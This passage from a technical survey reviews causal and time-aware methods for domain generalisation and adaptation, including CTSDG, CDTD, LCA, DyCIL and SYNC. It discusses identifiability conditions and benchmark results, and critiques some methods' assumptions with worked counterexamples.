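- $z_t\to x_t$: the state determines what the person looks like in the frame.
- $D\to b\to x_t$: the place determines the background $b$, which also appears in the frame.
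- $D\to z_t$: people may move differently in different places, for example more slowly in a care home.
- $z_1,\dots,z_T\to Y$: annotators name the activity from the movement.

The methods below assume that the last mechanism, from causes to label, is the same in every domain. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) is one of the works that allow for drift.

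### From the graph to the loss

The d-separation rule gives the independences that a graph implies. Two variables are independent given a set $S$ if $S$ blocks every path between them. A collider is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, like the variable that recorded whether two coins matched. $S$ blocks a path at a collider if it contains neither the collider nor any of its effects. At any other variable, $S$ blocks the path if it contains that variable.

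In the video graph, conditioning on all the states blocks the path $D\to z_t\to Y$. The path through the background, $D\to b\to x_t\leftarrow z_t\to Y$, is also blocked. So $Y\perp D\mid z_{1:T}$, which is the sufficiency condition. Conditioning only on the background leaves the path through the states open.

A single frame of someone halfway between sitting and standing does not show whether the person is sitting down or standing up. If 70% of such frames come from standing up in one domain and 40% in another, the posture in that frame violates sufficiency, but the movement over several frames satisfies it.

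Other independences depend on which arrows the graph contains, and each suggests its own loss term.

| Independence | When it holds in this graph | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| $Y\perp D\mid z_{1:T}$ | Always | IRM penalty, or the gap $L_i-L_d$ from the invariant information bottleneck |
| $z_{1:T}\perp D$ | $D$ affects no state | MMD or a domain adversary |
| $z_t\perp D\mid z_{t-1}$ | $D$ affects only the starting state | Penalty on differences between the domains' transition models, or one shared model |
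| $z_{t,i}\perp z_{t,j}\mid z_{t-1},D$ | No arrows between components of the state at the same moment | KL divergence to a prior that predicts each component separately from the past |

### What the order of events rules out

Data from a single domain cannot distinguish the chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ from its reverse. But if $X_1$ occurs before $Y$ and $Y$ before $X_2$, only the first chain is possible. In forecasting, every input precedes the label, so no input can be an effect of the label.

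Inputs can still be spurious if they share a hidden cause with the label. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. The reading also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, even if no storm is coming.

Time order also makes links easier to test. If all causes act with a delay and no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones, component $j$ of the state affects component $i$ when $z_{t-1,j}$ helps to predict $z_{t,i}$ after accounting for the rest of the past. This is the idea behind Granger causality. The test can fail when sampling is slow, because a cause and its effect may fall within the same time step. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) addresses both links within a time step and delayed links.

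### When can a model recover the latent states?

These tests need the states, but a video provides only pixels. The states are identifiable if every model that reproduces the distribution of the observations recovers them up to two ambiguities, order and scale:

$$\hat z_i=h_i\big(z_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ reorders the components and each $h_i$ is an invertible function of one component. *TRACE* (2026) explains that observations alone cannot settle the scale or warping of a component. A model may therefore measure hand speed in different units, but it may not mix hand speed with lighting. This matters for generalisation because a predictor can drop lighting only if some component contains lighting and nothing else. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) points out that the delayed links then follow too, since changing the units of each variable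 does not alter which variables are independent.

Unordered data are often not enough to identify the underlying features. Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Then $u=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

Now let each state depend on its own past, with coefficient 0.9 for $z_1$ and 0.2 for $z_2$. The part of each state that the past does not predict has variance $1-0.9^2=0.19$ for $z_1$ and $1-0.2^2=0.96$ for $z_2$. The unpredicted parts of $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of $-0.67$, so a method that requires the components to be independent given the past rejects $u$ and $v$.

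If both coefficients were 0.9, the correlation would be zero and the mixture would pass. In a second domain where one coefficient fell to 0.5, the correlation would be $-0.60$ and the mixture would fail again. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, prove that latent processes can be identifiable even when the causal influences stay fixed, and analyse how changes in the distribution help further.

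#### Sufficient change

Non-linear mixtures are harder to exclude. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism*, use a condition on how the past changes each state's distribution. Write $\eta_i=\ln p(z_{t,i}\mid z_{t-1})$. If the estimated components are independent given the past, then for any two of them, $j$ and $k$, and any past component $l$,

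$$\sum_i\left[\frac{\partial^3\eta_i}{\partial z_{t,i}^2\,\partial z_{t-1,l}}\,\frac{\partial z_{t,i}}{\partial\hat z_{t,j}}\frac{\partial z_{t,i}}{\partial\hat z_{t,k}}+\frac{\partial^2\eta_i}{\partial z_{t,i}\,\partial z_{t-1,l}}\,\frac{\partial^2 z_{t,i}}{\partial\hat z_{t,j}\,\partial\hat z_{t,k}}\right]=0.$$

In the sum, only the derivatives of $\eta_i$ vary with the past. Sufficient change means that, for $n$ states, the $2n$ vectors of these derivatives are linearly independent as functions of the past. The sum can then be zero for every past only if every factor multiplying a derivative is zero. In particular, $\frac{\partial z_{t,i}}{\partial\hat z_{t,j}}\frac{\partial z_{t,i}}{\partial\hat z_{t,k}}=0$, so each true state depends on only one estimated component.

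This condition fails whenever $z_{t,i}$ is a function of the past plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, because the third derivative is then zero everywhere. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, although recovery may still be possible, as in the linear example. The condition can hold if the past also affects the variance of the noise.

#### Invertible mixing and sparse links

The theorem also assumes that $x_t=g(z_t)$ with an invertible $g$, so that each observation determines the state. A single video frame shows where a hand is but not how fast it is moving, and it doesn't show a hand hidden behind a table. Without invertibility, two different states can produce the same frame, and an encoder that takes one frame at a time cannot distinguish them.

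Sparse links serve a different purpose, which is to limit false links in the learned graph. Once the states are known, Cai and colleagues treat the link from $z_{t-1,j}$ to $z_{t,i}$ as missing if the derivative of $z_{t,i}$ with respect to $z_{t-1,j}$ is zero. Without a sparsity penalty, training does little to make a flexible network's unneeded derivatives exactly zero, so the graph may contain many false links.

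*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) shows that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one theory. Finding latent variables requires some known invariance, which need not be causal. In temporal methods, the invariance is that part of the state follows the same transition distribution. Learning the graph often requires explicit causal assumptions, such as interventions. The paper also shows that identification fails if the remaining variables do not vary enough, because the encoder can then mix them into the invariant part undetected. Pseudo-invariant features go unnoticed for much the same reason.

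### A hand-drawn graph for driving

*Causal-based Time Series Domain Generalization for Vehicle Intention Prediction* (Hu, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2021) assumes the causal graph is known. Two cars approach a point where their paths cross, and the task is to predict from one second of movement whether a car will pass first or yield. A domain is a driving area with its own road layout, speed limit and traffic rules.

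In the causal graph, the driver's style $O$ and the event $E$, which includes the cars' initial speeds and positions, cause the features $X_C$ that determine the label. The domain and the event cause other features, $X_{NC}$, such as when the drivers begin to negotiate. Both sets of features produce the recorded trajectories $X$. Driving style may correlate with the domain, since habits differ between countries.

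Hu and colleagues read three independences from this graph:

- $Y\perp D\mid X_C$. They therefore predict the label from an estimate of $X_C$, using an ordinary classification loss.
- $X_C\perp D\mid E,O$. The same driver in the same situation should show the same causal features on any road. Nobody observes $O$, so the method instead penalises the distance between examples that have the same label but come from different domains.
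- $Z\perp D\mid X$, where $Z$ is the representation. This is true of any encoder that computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, including one that copies the speed limit, so it does not make $Z$ domain-invariant as the paper suggests.

The condition that replaces the second independence is an extra assumption. If drivers are more aggressive in one region, those who yield there may differ from those who yield elsewhere, and the penalty would suppress that difference. The risk is smaller in the experiment because the labels are balanced in every domain, and with balanced labels conditional invariance also implies sufficiency.

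The model, called CTSDG, trains as follows:

1. Pair each example with a random example that has the same label and comes from another domain.
2. A variational recurrent network reads the trajectories step by step. At each step it computes a random latent $z_t$ from the current input and the past.
3. A contrastive loss pulls examples of the same class from different domains together and pushes different classes apart. Each example's partner is then updated to its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain.
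4. After a set number of passes, the model minimises the classification loss, the recurrent network's loss and the distance between partners together.

The recurrent network's loss includes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for $z_t$ and a prediction of $z_t$ from the past. On average, this divergence is an upper bound on the new information that $z_t$ takes from the current input, so it is a temporal version of the variational bottleneck. But the same loss also rewards accurate reconstruction of the input, and the loss has a weight of only 0.0001, so it probably helps more by modelling the movement than by discarding information.

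The data came from three areas at an American roundabout and one motorway-style merge in China. The table gives accuracy in areas not used in training.

| Test domain | ERM | IRM | Best other method | CTSDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, average of three areas | 90.5% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| Roundabout, hardest area | 76.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| China, average over four training sets | 73.0% | 73.8% | 78.8% | 83.0% |
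| China, trained on all three roundabout areas | 80.4% | 76.3% | 85.0% | 85.5% |

The Chinese data contain only 138 examples, so the lead in the last row amounts to less than one example. The larger gains occur when training covers only two areas. In a separate comparison, modelling time contributed more than finding good pairs. Removing the recurrent network's loss lowered average accuracy from 91.8% to 86.6%, while replacing learned pairs with random ones lowered it to 88.7%.

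### Frozen dynamics for recognising actions

An independence can also determine which parts of a network to leave unchanged during adaptation. In *Learning Causal Domain-Invariant Temporal Dynamics for Few-Shot Action Recognition*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt a video model to new kinds of action from a few labelled clips per class. They reason that the laws of motion are the same in every video, so a model of how states evolve should transfer to the new actions.

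CDTD takes the general layout of the causal graph as given and learns the functions that relate its variables. The state $z_t^d$ depends on the previous state and on domain information $z_t^u$, which the network estimates from the video. Given these two variables, the next state is independent of which data set the clip came from. The graph has no arrow directly from $z_t^u$ to the frame, so a change of camera can affect the frame only through the states.

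Training has two phases:

1. On the original data, learn an encoder, an estimator of domain information, a transition model and a decoder, all without labels. The loss combines reconstruction with a KL divergence between the encoder's states and the transition model's predictions. Then train a classifier on the states.
2. On the new clips, freeze the transition model and the decoder. Update the encoder and the domain estimator, then the classifier.

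On Something-Else, a collection of clips of people handling objects, CDTD reached 48.5% accuracy with five clips per class and 63.9% with ten. The best competitor with the same type of loss scored 44.9% and 58.2%. Versions of CDTD that also updated the transition model, the decoder or both scored 44.8–46.2% with five clips and 58.3–61.3% with ten.

The benefit of freezing is consistent with invariant dynamics, but it could also arise because training fewer weights reduces overfitting when there are only five examples per class. Li, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on the original and new data and found that plots of their transitions overlapped closely, which is some independent support for invariance. They acknowledge that they have no generalisation bound for deciding which parts should stay fixed.

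The encoder also computes each state from a single frame. In the paper's example, the latent state includes velocity, which one frame does not reveal, so the invertibility condition is doubtful.

### Learning the links and aligning them

Fixed dynamics are a strong assumption. Less water slows the growth of many plants, for example, but by different amounts. *Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes that domains share links but not their strengths. It uses sparse associations between the measured variables instead of causal links, because finding the causal graph is difficult.

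Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to latent states. In a video, the causal links are between the movements of joints rather than between pixels. Their method, latent causality alignment (LCA), assumes that the causal links between states are the same in both domains, while the transition probabilities may differ. It learns these links from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, so it is suited to domain adaptation but not to unseen domains.

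1. An encoder estimates the states, and a decoder reconstructs the observations from them.
2. For each state, a small network computes the noise $\hat\epsilon_{t,i}$ that would explain its current value given the past.
3. The derivatives of $\hat\epsilon_{t,i}$ with respect to each past state form a matrix $J$. An $L_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, pushes unneeded links towards zero.
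4. An entry above a threshold counts as a link. Where a link is present in only one domain, the alignment loss pulls the target's entry towards the source's.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and two entries of $J$ are 0.8 and 0.02 in the source, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the target. The first link exists in both domains, so the difference in its strength adds nothing to the loss. The second exists only in the target and adds $|0.02-0.3|=0.28$.

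The threshold is a weak point because identifiability does not fix the scale of each state. Measuring a past state in units ten times smaller would reduce the 0.3 to 0.03, and the link would disappear from the learned graph even though the process had not changed.

LCA had an average F1 score of 0.95 over ten transfers on data from motion sensors worn by 30 people, each treated as a domain. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Deep CORAL scored 0.89 and domain-adversarial training 0.56. On two video collections, LCA's average accuracy was 94.3%, against 93.4% for the best earlier method. The lead was six more correct clips out of 360 when transferring in one direction between the collections, and one more out of 571 in the other. Removing any one of the loss terms for reconstruction, the KL divergence, sparsity or alignment lowered accuracy on the videos. These results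 show that the penalties help prediction, but they don't show that the learned links are the true ones.

### Networks whose links change

In research on social and citation networks, "graph" can also mean the network data itself, in which a link might record that two people wrote a paper together in 2005. An arrow in a causal graph, by contrast, means that intervening on one variable would change another. In a causal graph, the entire network at time $t$ is a single variable, $G_t$.

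Researchers want to know which past links are a stable basis for predicting new ones. Tieu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Link Selector for Spatial-Temporal Out-of-Distribution Problem*, give the example of predicting citations between papers on data mining, a new field, from earlier citations in information theory and databases. Their method, OOD-Linker, learns no causal graph. It keeps a set of links $K_t$ at each time, chosen by an information bottleneck:

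$$\max_{K}\ I(Y_{T+1};K_{1:T})-\beta\,I(G_{1:T};K_{1:T}),$$

where $Y_{T+1}$ records whether the link in question appears next.

A selector network gives each past link a probability of being kept, based on the current network and the links it kept before. A second network predicts the same probability from the earlier selections alone. The KL divergence between the two networks' probabilities, summed over time, is an upper bound on the second information term. The usual cross-entropy loss handles the first. If the selector keeps a link with probability 0.9 and the second network predicts 0.5, the penalty is 0.37 nats. If the second network also predicts 0.9, the penalty is zero.

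The penalty therefore favours selections that are predictable from the past. It does not compare domains, so a spurious pattern that persists throughout training is penalised no more than a causal one. As in the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues, an information penalty without an invariance constraint most plausibly works when the spurious links are redundant.

*Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) presents a causal graph in which a causal factor and an environmental factor together produce $G_t$, and $G_t$ produces the label. This graph has a path from the environment to the label through $G_t$, so the claim that a stable part of the network is enough for prediction is a separate assumption.

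The DyCIL method takes this causal graph as given and learns which links in the network belong to the stable part. It scores every link and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed share of the total. It then learns a distribution of environments from the remaining links, draws many artificial environments from it, and penalises the variance of the loss across them. It does not apply a bottleneck to the selected links.

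Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with IRM and with EAGLE, an earlier method that also models hidden environments. The table shows the area under the curve for predicting links, where chance is 50%. They tested Collab and ACT, which are real networks, under a change of domain. The synthetic data have an artificial shift of adjustable strength.

| Method | Collab | ACT | Synthetic, weakest shift | Synthetic, strongest shift |
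|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 75.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| EAGLE | 84.2% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| OOD-Linker | 85.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% |
| DyCIL | 86.5% | 85.7% | 91.0% | 83.3% |

The bottleneck performs about as well as DyCIL on the real networks but worse than both environment-based methods on the synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the fact that OOD-Linker does not account for the environment, and this explanation is consistent with its objective.

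DyCIL was also tested on a synthetic network where the right links are known, because only small house-shaped groups of links determine each node's label. During training, DyCIL selected a growing share of these groups, and its accuracy rose with that share. Over the last three time steps, as unfamiliar patterns became more common, its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.0%, while the best competitor's fell from 77.9% to 66.7%.

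## What can be learned when the causes of the label drift?

The methods in the previous section mostly assume that the relationship between causes and label stays the same, but it can drift too. *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from income, career and marital status. As society changes, so do typical incomes and careers, and so does the risk of default that a given income or career implies.

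In evolving domain generalisation, a model trains on the first $T$ domains of a time-ordered sequence $D_1,D_2,\dots$ and must predict labels in later ones. Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, assume that consecutive domains differ by at most $\epsilon$ under some measure of distance. This limits the size of each step but not its direction. A random walk can satisfy the condition, but its direction is unpredictable, so a method also needs some pattern in the steps that continues after training ends.

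### What a purely invariant representation loses

Xie and colleagues analyse a Gaussian model like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ for a label $y=\pm1$. Their model replaces the spurious features with dynamic features of mean $y\mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ depends on its earlier values. They state that in any domain, some classifier using both kinds of feature has lower risk than the best classifier using only the invariant features.

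For example, suppose there is one feature of each kind, both with noise variance 1, and let $\mu_c=1$. In four training years $\mu_t$ is 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and it keeps falling by 0.5 a year. Three years after the last training year it is $-1$, so the dynamic feature's correlation with the label has reversed.

| Classifier | Accuracy three years after training |
|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84% |
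| Both features, least squares on the pooled training data | 51% |
| Both features, best weights for the last training year | 67% |
| Both features, with $\mu_t=-1$ forecast correctly | 92% |

An invariant representation gives up the 8 points between the first row and the last, but its accuracy doesn't depend on a forecast of $\mu_t$. A classifier built for $\mu_t=1$ would be right only half the time in that year. When $\mu_t\neq0$, the theorem shows that a better classifier exists, but finding it requires knowing $\mu_t$ in a domain with no available data.

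### Separating the static part from the changing part

A model has to isolate what is drifting before it can forecast the drift. Qin and colleagues' LSSAE is an autoencoder with three latent codes. The static code $z^c$ holds what stays the same, $z_t^w$ follows drift in the inputs, and $z_t^v$ follows drift in the labels. A decoder reconstructs the input from $z^c$ and $z_t^w$, while a classifier predicts the label from $z^c$ and $z_t^v$. Recurrent networks learn how the two drifting codes change over time. On rotated handwritten digits, holding $z^c$ fixed and advancing $z_t^w$ produced the same digit at a gradually changing angle.

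LSSAE never uses $z_t^w$ for prediction. This code absorbs changes such as rotation to keep them out of the static code. However, Qin and colleagues suspected that static information was leaking into the dynamic codes, because this improves reconstruction, so they limited how much the dynamic codes' distributions can change from one domain to the next.

Xie and colleagues object that such a limit also prevents the codes from following complicated drifts. Their method, MISTS, penalises the information that a static code $z_c$ and a dynamic code $z_t$ share, and predicts from both. Apart from its classification loss, it maximises

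$$\text{reconstruction}-\alpha(K_c+K_t)+\beta\big[I(z_c;x_t)+I(z_t;x_t)-I(z_t;z_c)\big],$$

where $K_c$ and $K_t$ are the KL divergences from the two encoders to their priors. As in the variational bottleneck, each divergence includes the information that its code takes from the input, but the terms with weight $\beta$ reward the same information. If $\alpha=\beta$, the information about the input therefore cancels, leaving a penalty on $I(z_t;z_c)$ and on departures from the priors. MISTS with equal weights is thus not an information bottleneck. It discourages the two codes from duplicating each other, but puts no price on what they carry about the input.

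The methods also adapt their classifiers differently. MISTS generates a new linear classifier for each domain, while LSSAE has one linear layer that takes $z^c$ and $z_t^v$ as inputs. If the layer concatenates these inputs, $z_t^v$ can only add a constant to each class's score. LSSAE can then adjust to a change in how common a class is, but it can't reverse a feature's relationship to the label. This may be one reason it did poorly on Sine-C, a synthetic data set in which all labels flip from the sixth of 24 domains onwards, scoring 60.8% against 61.5% for ERM. Qin and colleagues attribute the poor result to how abruptly the labels change.

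### Daylight at the traffic camera

A changing feature can also be spurious. CalTran contains images from a fixed traffic camera, and the task is to decide whether any car is in or approaching the intersection. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most images with cars come from the daytime, while most without cars come from the evening or night. A network can therefore rely on the lighting and ignore the vehicles. It will then miss a car at night and report one on an empty road at noon.

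Daylight changes predictably, so a method that keeps every predictable feature will keep it. He et al. therefore split both the static and the dynamic features into causal and spurious ones, and add a drift factor for changes in the labelling mechanism. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Factor | Symbol | Example at the camera | Direct cause of the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static causal | $Z_c^{st}$ | The outline of a car | Yes |
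| Static spurious | $Z_s^{st}$ | A mark that the camera stamps on its images | No |
| Dynamic causal | $Z_c^{dy}$ | Headlights, which show a car only after dark | Yes |
| Dynamic spurious | $Z_s^{dy}$ | The brightness of the sky | No |
| Drift | $Z^d$ | A change in how near a car must be to count as "approaching" | Yes |

In the causal graph, a global variable $G$ produces the two static factors, and a time-varying local variable $L$ produces the other three. All the factors except $Z^d$ produce the image. The graph implies that the two spurious factors add no information about the label once the two causal factors and the drift factor are known.

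The drift factor is essential here because without it the path $Z_s^{dy}\leftarrow L\to Z^d\to Y$ stays open, and the sky could still help predict the label even when all the causal features are known.

### How SYNC learns the factors

He and colleagues' method, SYNC, extends the sequential autoencoder of LSSAE. One training step works as follows:

1. A static encoder computes $z_t^{st}$ from each image. A dynamic encoder with a recurrent memory computes $z_t^{dy}$ from the image and the earlier dynamic codes.
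2. A decoder reconstructs the image from both codes. KL terms pull the static code towards a standard Gaussian and the dynamic code towards a forecast from its own past.
3. A third encoder reads the labels and outputs a categorical drift factor $z_t^d$. A further KL term pulls it towards a forecast from earlier drift factors.
4. Two small networks, the masks, score the dimensions of the static and dynamic features and keep the highest-scoring 60%. The method treats these as the causal features.
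5. A linear classifier predicts the label from the masked features and $z_t^d$.

The drift encoder's input includes the label that the classifier has to predict. Only the KL term in step 3 discourages the encoder from including that label in its output.

SYNC then adds three information terms, each summed over time, to the losses of the autoencoder and the classifier. It minimises one and maximises the other two.

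| Quantity | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $I(z_t^{st};z_t^{dy})$ | Minimise | Stop the static and dynamic codes from sharing content |
| $I(\Phi_c^{st}(X_t);\Phi_c^{st}(X_{t-1})\mid Y)$ | Maximise | Choose static features that persist between domains within a class |
| $I(\Phi_c^{dy}(X_t);\Phi_c^{st}(X_t)\mid Y)$ | Maximise | Choose dynamic features that are related to the static causal ones |

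Here $\Phi_c^{st}$ and $\Phi_c^{dy}$ are the masked static and dynamic features. The classification loss also maximises their information about the label, and this should exclude features that persist but don't help predict it.

The first and third rows are consistent because the third conditions on the label. In the graph, the static and dynamic causal features both cause $Y$. Two independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is known, as the two coin tosses did for someone who knew whether they matched. This argument assumes that the features cause the label. If the label causes the features instead, conditioning on it may remove their dependence.

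SYNC estimates the minimised term from the encoders' densities within each batch. For the maximised ones it uses a contrastive loss. In the static case, each image has one partner with the same label from the previous domain and several comparison images with other labels. Training maximises

$$\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}},$$

where $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the image and its partner, the $s_i^-$ are its similarities to the comparison images, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them.

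This loss doesn't measure the quantity in the table. Two images drawn separately from two given domains, sharing only their label, are independent given that label, so their conditional mutual information is zero for every representation. The loss rewards features that are similar within a class and different between classes. In effect it reduces variation within each class, so it is closer to Nguyen and colleagues' penalty on $H(Z\mid Y)$ than to a reward for extra information. In the published training procedure, these two losses update only the masks.

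To predict in a new domain, SYNC computes the static features from the image and forecasts the drift factor from its past values. The encoder computes the dynamic features by combining the image with a memory state stored from the previous domain, and the new states replace the old ones before the next domain begins. The model therefore needs no labels from the new domains, but its predictions in later domains depend on the unlabelled images it has processed since training.

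### A watermark that passes the test

He and colleagues state a theorem that minimising SYNC's loss gives the optimal causal predictor in every domain. The proof assumes that causal features are more predictable from one another than spurious features are. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy because causal factors "typically exhibit greater similarity".

A watermark can violate this condition. Suppose two cameras each stamp their own mark on every image. The first overlooks a busy road and the second a quiet one, so the first camera's mark appears on 95% of the images with cars and 5% of those without. A car-outline detector is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the camera and of earlier errors. Each image is paired with one from the same camera in the previous domain, and the cameras swap roads after training.

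| Features kept | $I(Z_t;Z_{t-1}\mid Y)$ | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Watermark | 0.29 bits | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 0.29 bits | 95% | 5% |

Given the label, an earlier outline says nothing about the current one, while an earlier watermark identifies the current one with certainty. Maximising the conditional information therefore rules out the outline alone. Between the other two options, the classification loss prefers to keep both, because the outline adds some information about the label. But whenever the two disagree, the best classifier in training follows the watermark, so the swap reverses almost every prediction. (A single mark that was the same on every image would be harmless, since it has no entropy and can't predict anything.)

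The proof excludes this case by assuming that spurious features are independent of the previous domain's features, given all the information about the current domain. The watermark violates this assumption, with a conditional dependence of 0.29 bits instead of zero. The supporting proposition also has a gap, because it compares how strongly a causal and a spurious feature relate to an earlier causal feature, whereas the training objective relates each representation to its own past. The objective can therefore favour a spurious feature that is strongly related to its own past.

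The contrastive loss doesn't remove the problem. It rewards separation between classes, and the watermark separates them better than the outline does, so the loss favours a mask that keeps the watermark. Penalising $I(z_t^{st};z_t^{dy})$ doesn't help either, because both features are static and can be encoded together. A penalty on $I(Y;D\mid Z)$ could expose the watermark if the cameras' traffic differed between training domains, but SYNC has no such term.

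### Accuracy on the test sequences

The standard tests include two synthetic problems, Circle and Sine, in which points in a plane drift relative to a curved boundary. The others are handwritten digits rotated by increasing angles, American school portraits labelled by gender, the CalTran images, electricity records labelled as morning or afternoon, and news articles labelled by how widely people shared them. About the first half of each sequence is for training, the next sixth for choosing settings and the last third for testing.

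He and colleagues compared SYNC with 20 methods, but not with MISTS. The first three columns below come from their experiments and the last two from those of Xie and colleagues. LSSAE appears in both sets of experiments, but its scores on Circle differ by 10 points, so SYNC and MISTS are easiest to compare by their gains over LSSAE.

| Data set | ERM | LSSAE | SYNC | LSSAE (Xie) | MISTS (Xie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
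| Circle | 49.9% | 73.8% | 84.7% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Sine | 63.0% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Rotated digits | 43.6% | 46.4% | 50.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| Portraits | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.8% | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| CalTran | 66.3% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Electricity | 71.0% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| News | 65.9% | 66.0% | 65.6% | – | – |

SYNC has the highest average over the seven data sets, at 73.1%. The best competitor, SDE-EDG, which models drift with stochastic differential equations, averages 71.9% and does better than SYNC on the rotated digits. ERM averages 63.9% and IRM 62.1%. The invariant information bottleneck's seven scores average 65.2%, although the paper reports an overall figure of 62.1% for it. SYNC's lead is larger in the hardest test domain of each data set, where it averages 63.4%, against 58.1% for the next best method and 51.9% for ERM.

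About three quarters of SYNC's average gain over ERM comes from Circle and Sine. The gain is 3.0 points on the portraits and 5.9 on CalTran, but under a point on the electricity data and slightly negative on the news data. Similarly, most of MISTS's average gain over LSSAE comes from Sine and Sine-C, where it scored 70.1% against LSSAE's 63.6%.

The CalTran result needs careful interpretation because the daily cycle accounts for much of what a model can predict on this benchmark, even though daylight is a poor guide to whether a particular image contains a car. The 5,450 images were taken three minutes apart and cover about 11 days, so if there are no gaps, each of the 34 domains lasts about eight hours. Consistent with this cycle, most methods reach around 90% in every third test domain, presumably at night when the road is nearly empty. Two of the weaker baselines have almost identical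 scores, as if both gave the same answer to nearly every image. If they do, their scores indicate how common each class is in each domain. A rule that ignored the images and used only the time of day would then be right in about 69% of cases, 3 points below SYNC.

### What the information terms contribute

He and colleagues added SYNC's information terms one at a time on the rotated digits.

| Version of SYNC | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst test domain |
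|---|---|---|
| No information terms | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| Minimised term only | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Minimised term and static causal term | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| Minimised term and dynamic causal term | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| All three | 50.8% | 45.8% |

Minimising information between the codes contributes 1.6 of the 6.7 points, and the two maximised terms contribute the rest. The contrastive loss mainly rewards class separation, so most of the improvement probably comes from better-separated classes. The static term helps more in the worst domain and the dynamic term helps more on average, which is consistent with static features being safer when a forecast is wrong.

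The effect reported in MISTS is similar in size. On the same digits, a version that predicts from the static code alone scored 44.3% without the mutual-information terms and 45.7% with them. The standard deviations are 1.4 and 1.1 points, so the difference could be noise. The full method scored 47.5%, but Xie and colleagues don't report a version that drops only the information terms from it. Removing the adaptive classifier had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 42.1%.

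Predicting from the dynamic code alone gave 10.2% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits, as expected given that a digit's angle doesn't indicate which digit it is. The Gaussian model, in which dynamic features predict the label by themselves, therefore doesn't describe this data set. The angle may still help the classifier interpret the static code.

The evidence that forecasting the label drift helps LSSAE is weak. On the electricity data, LSSAE scored 71.1% with a learned forecast of $z_t^v$, 71.0% with a fixed uniform distribution in its place, and 70.7% without $z_t^v$.

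### How far ahead do the tests reach?

The tests end between 9 and 15 domains after the last training domain. The length of a domain ranges from eight hours at the traffic camera to about three years in the portraits. The dates below assume domains of equal length.

| Data set | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | About 1905–1965 | About 1981–2013 |
| CalTran | First 6 days | Last 3 days, ending 5 days after training |
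| News | Months 1–12 | Months 17–24 |
| Rotated digits | 0°–90° | 130°–180° |

On Circle, LSSAE scores above 93% in the first four test domains but only 46–52% in the last four, where SYNC scores 67–85%. On the rotated digits, SYNC falls from 65.1% at 130° to 46.6% at 180°, while ERM falls from 56.8% to 43.6%. In the portraits, however, the earliest test domain is the hardest for both methods, so difficulty doesn't always increase with distance from the training domains.

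Sudden changes remain difficult. On a version of Circle whose boundary jumps once, SYNC averaged 66.7%, behind the 68.7% of MMD-LSAE, a successor to LSSAE, although SYNC did better on the worst test domain. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) rules out such jumps by assuming that $P(Y\mid X)$ changes smoothly. Its method forecasts the predictive model's weights at any future moment instead of a fixed number of steps ahead, and *FreKoo++* (2026) treats this continuous version as one of the field's two standard problems. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) forecasts how to average several models trained for different periods.

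Forecasting weights has a mixed record on larger problems. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested simple versions with models of 70 to 770 million parameters on tasks that included news summarisation and the classification of satellite images. One version averages past weights, and another continues the most recent change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

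No method consistently beat the latest available model, and the best $\alpha$ was sometimes negative, which means stepping back towards the older weights. They did not test methods that separate latent factors, such as He and colleagues' SYNC. But the SYNC experiments lack the comparison they recommend, since none of the 20 baselines is a model trained only on the most recent domain. In the Gaussian example above, training only on the most recent domain reached 67%, while training on the pooled data reached 51%.

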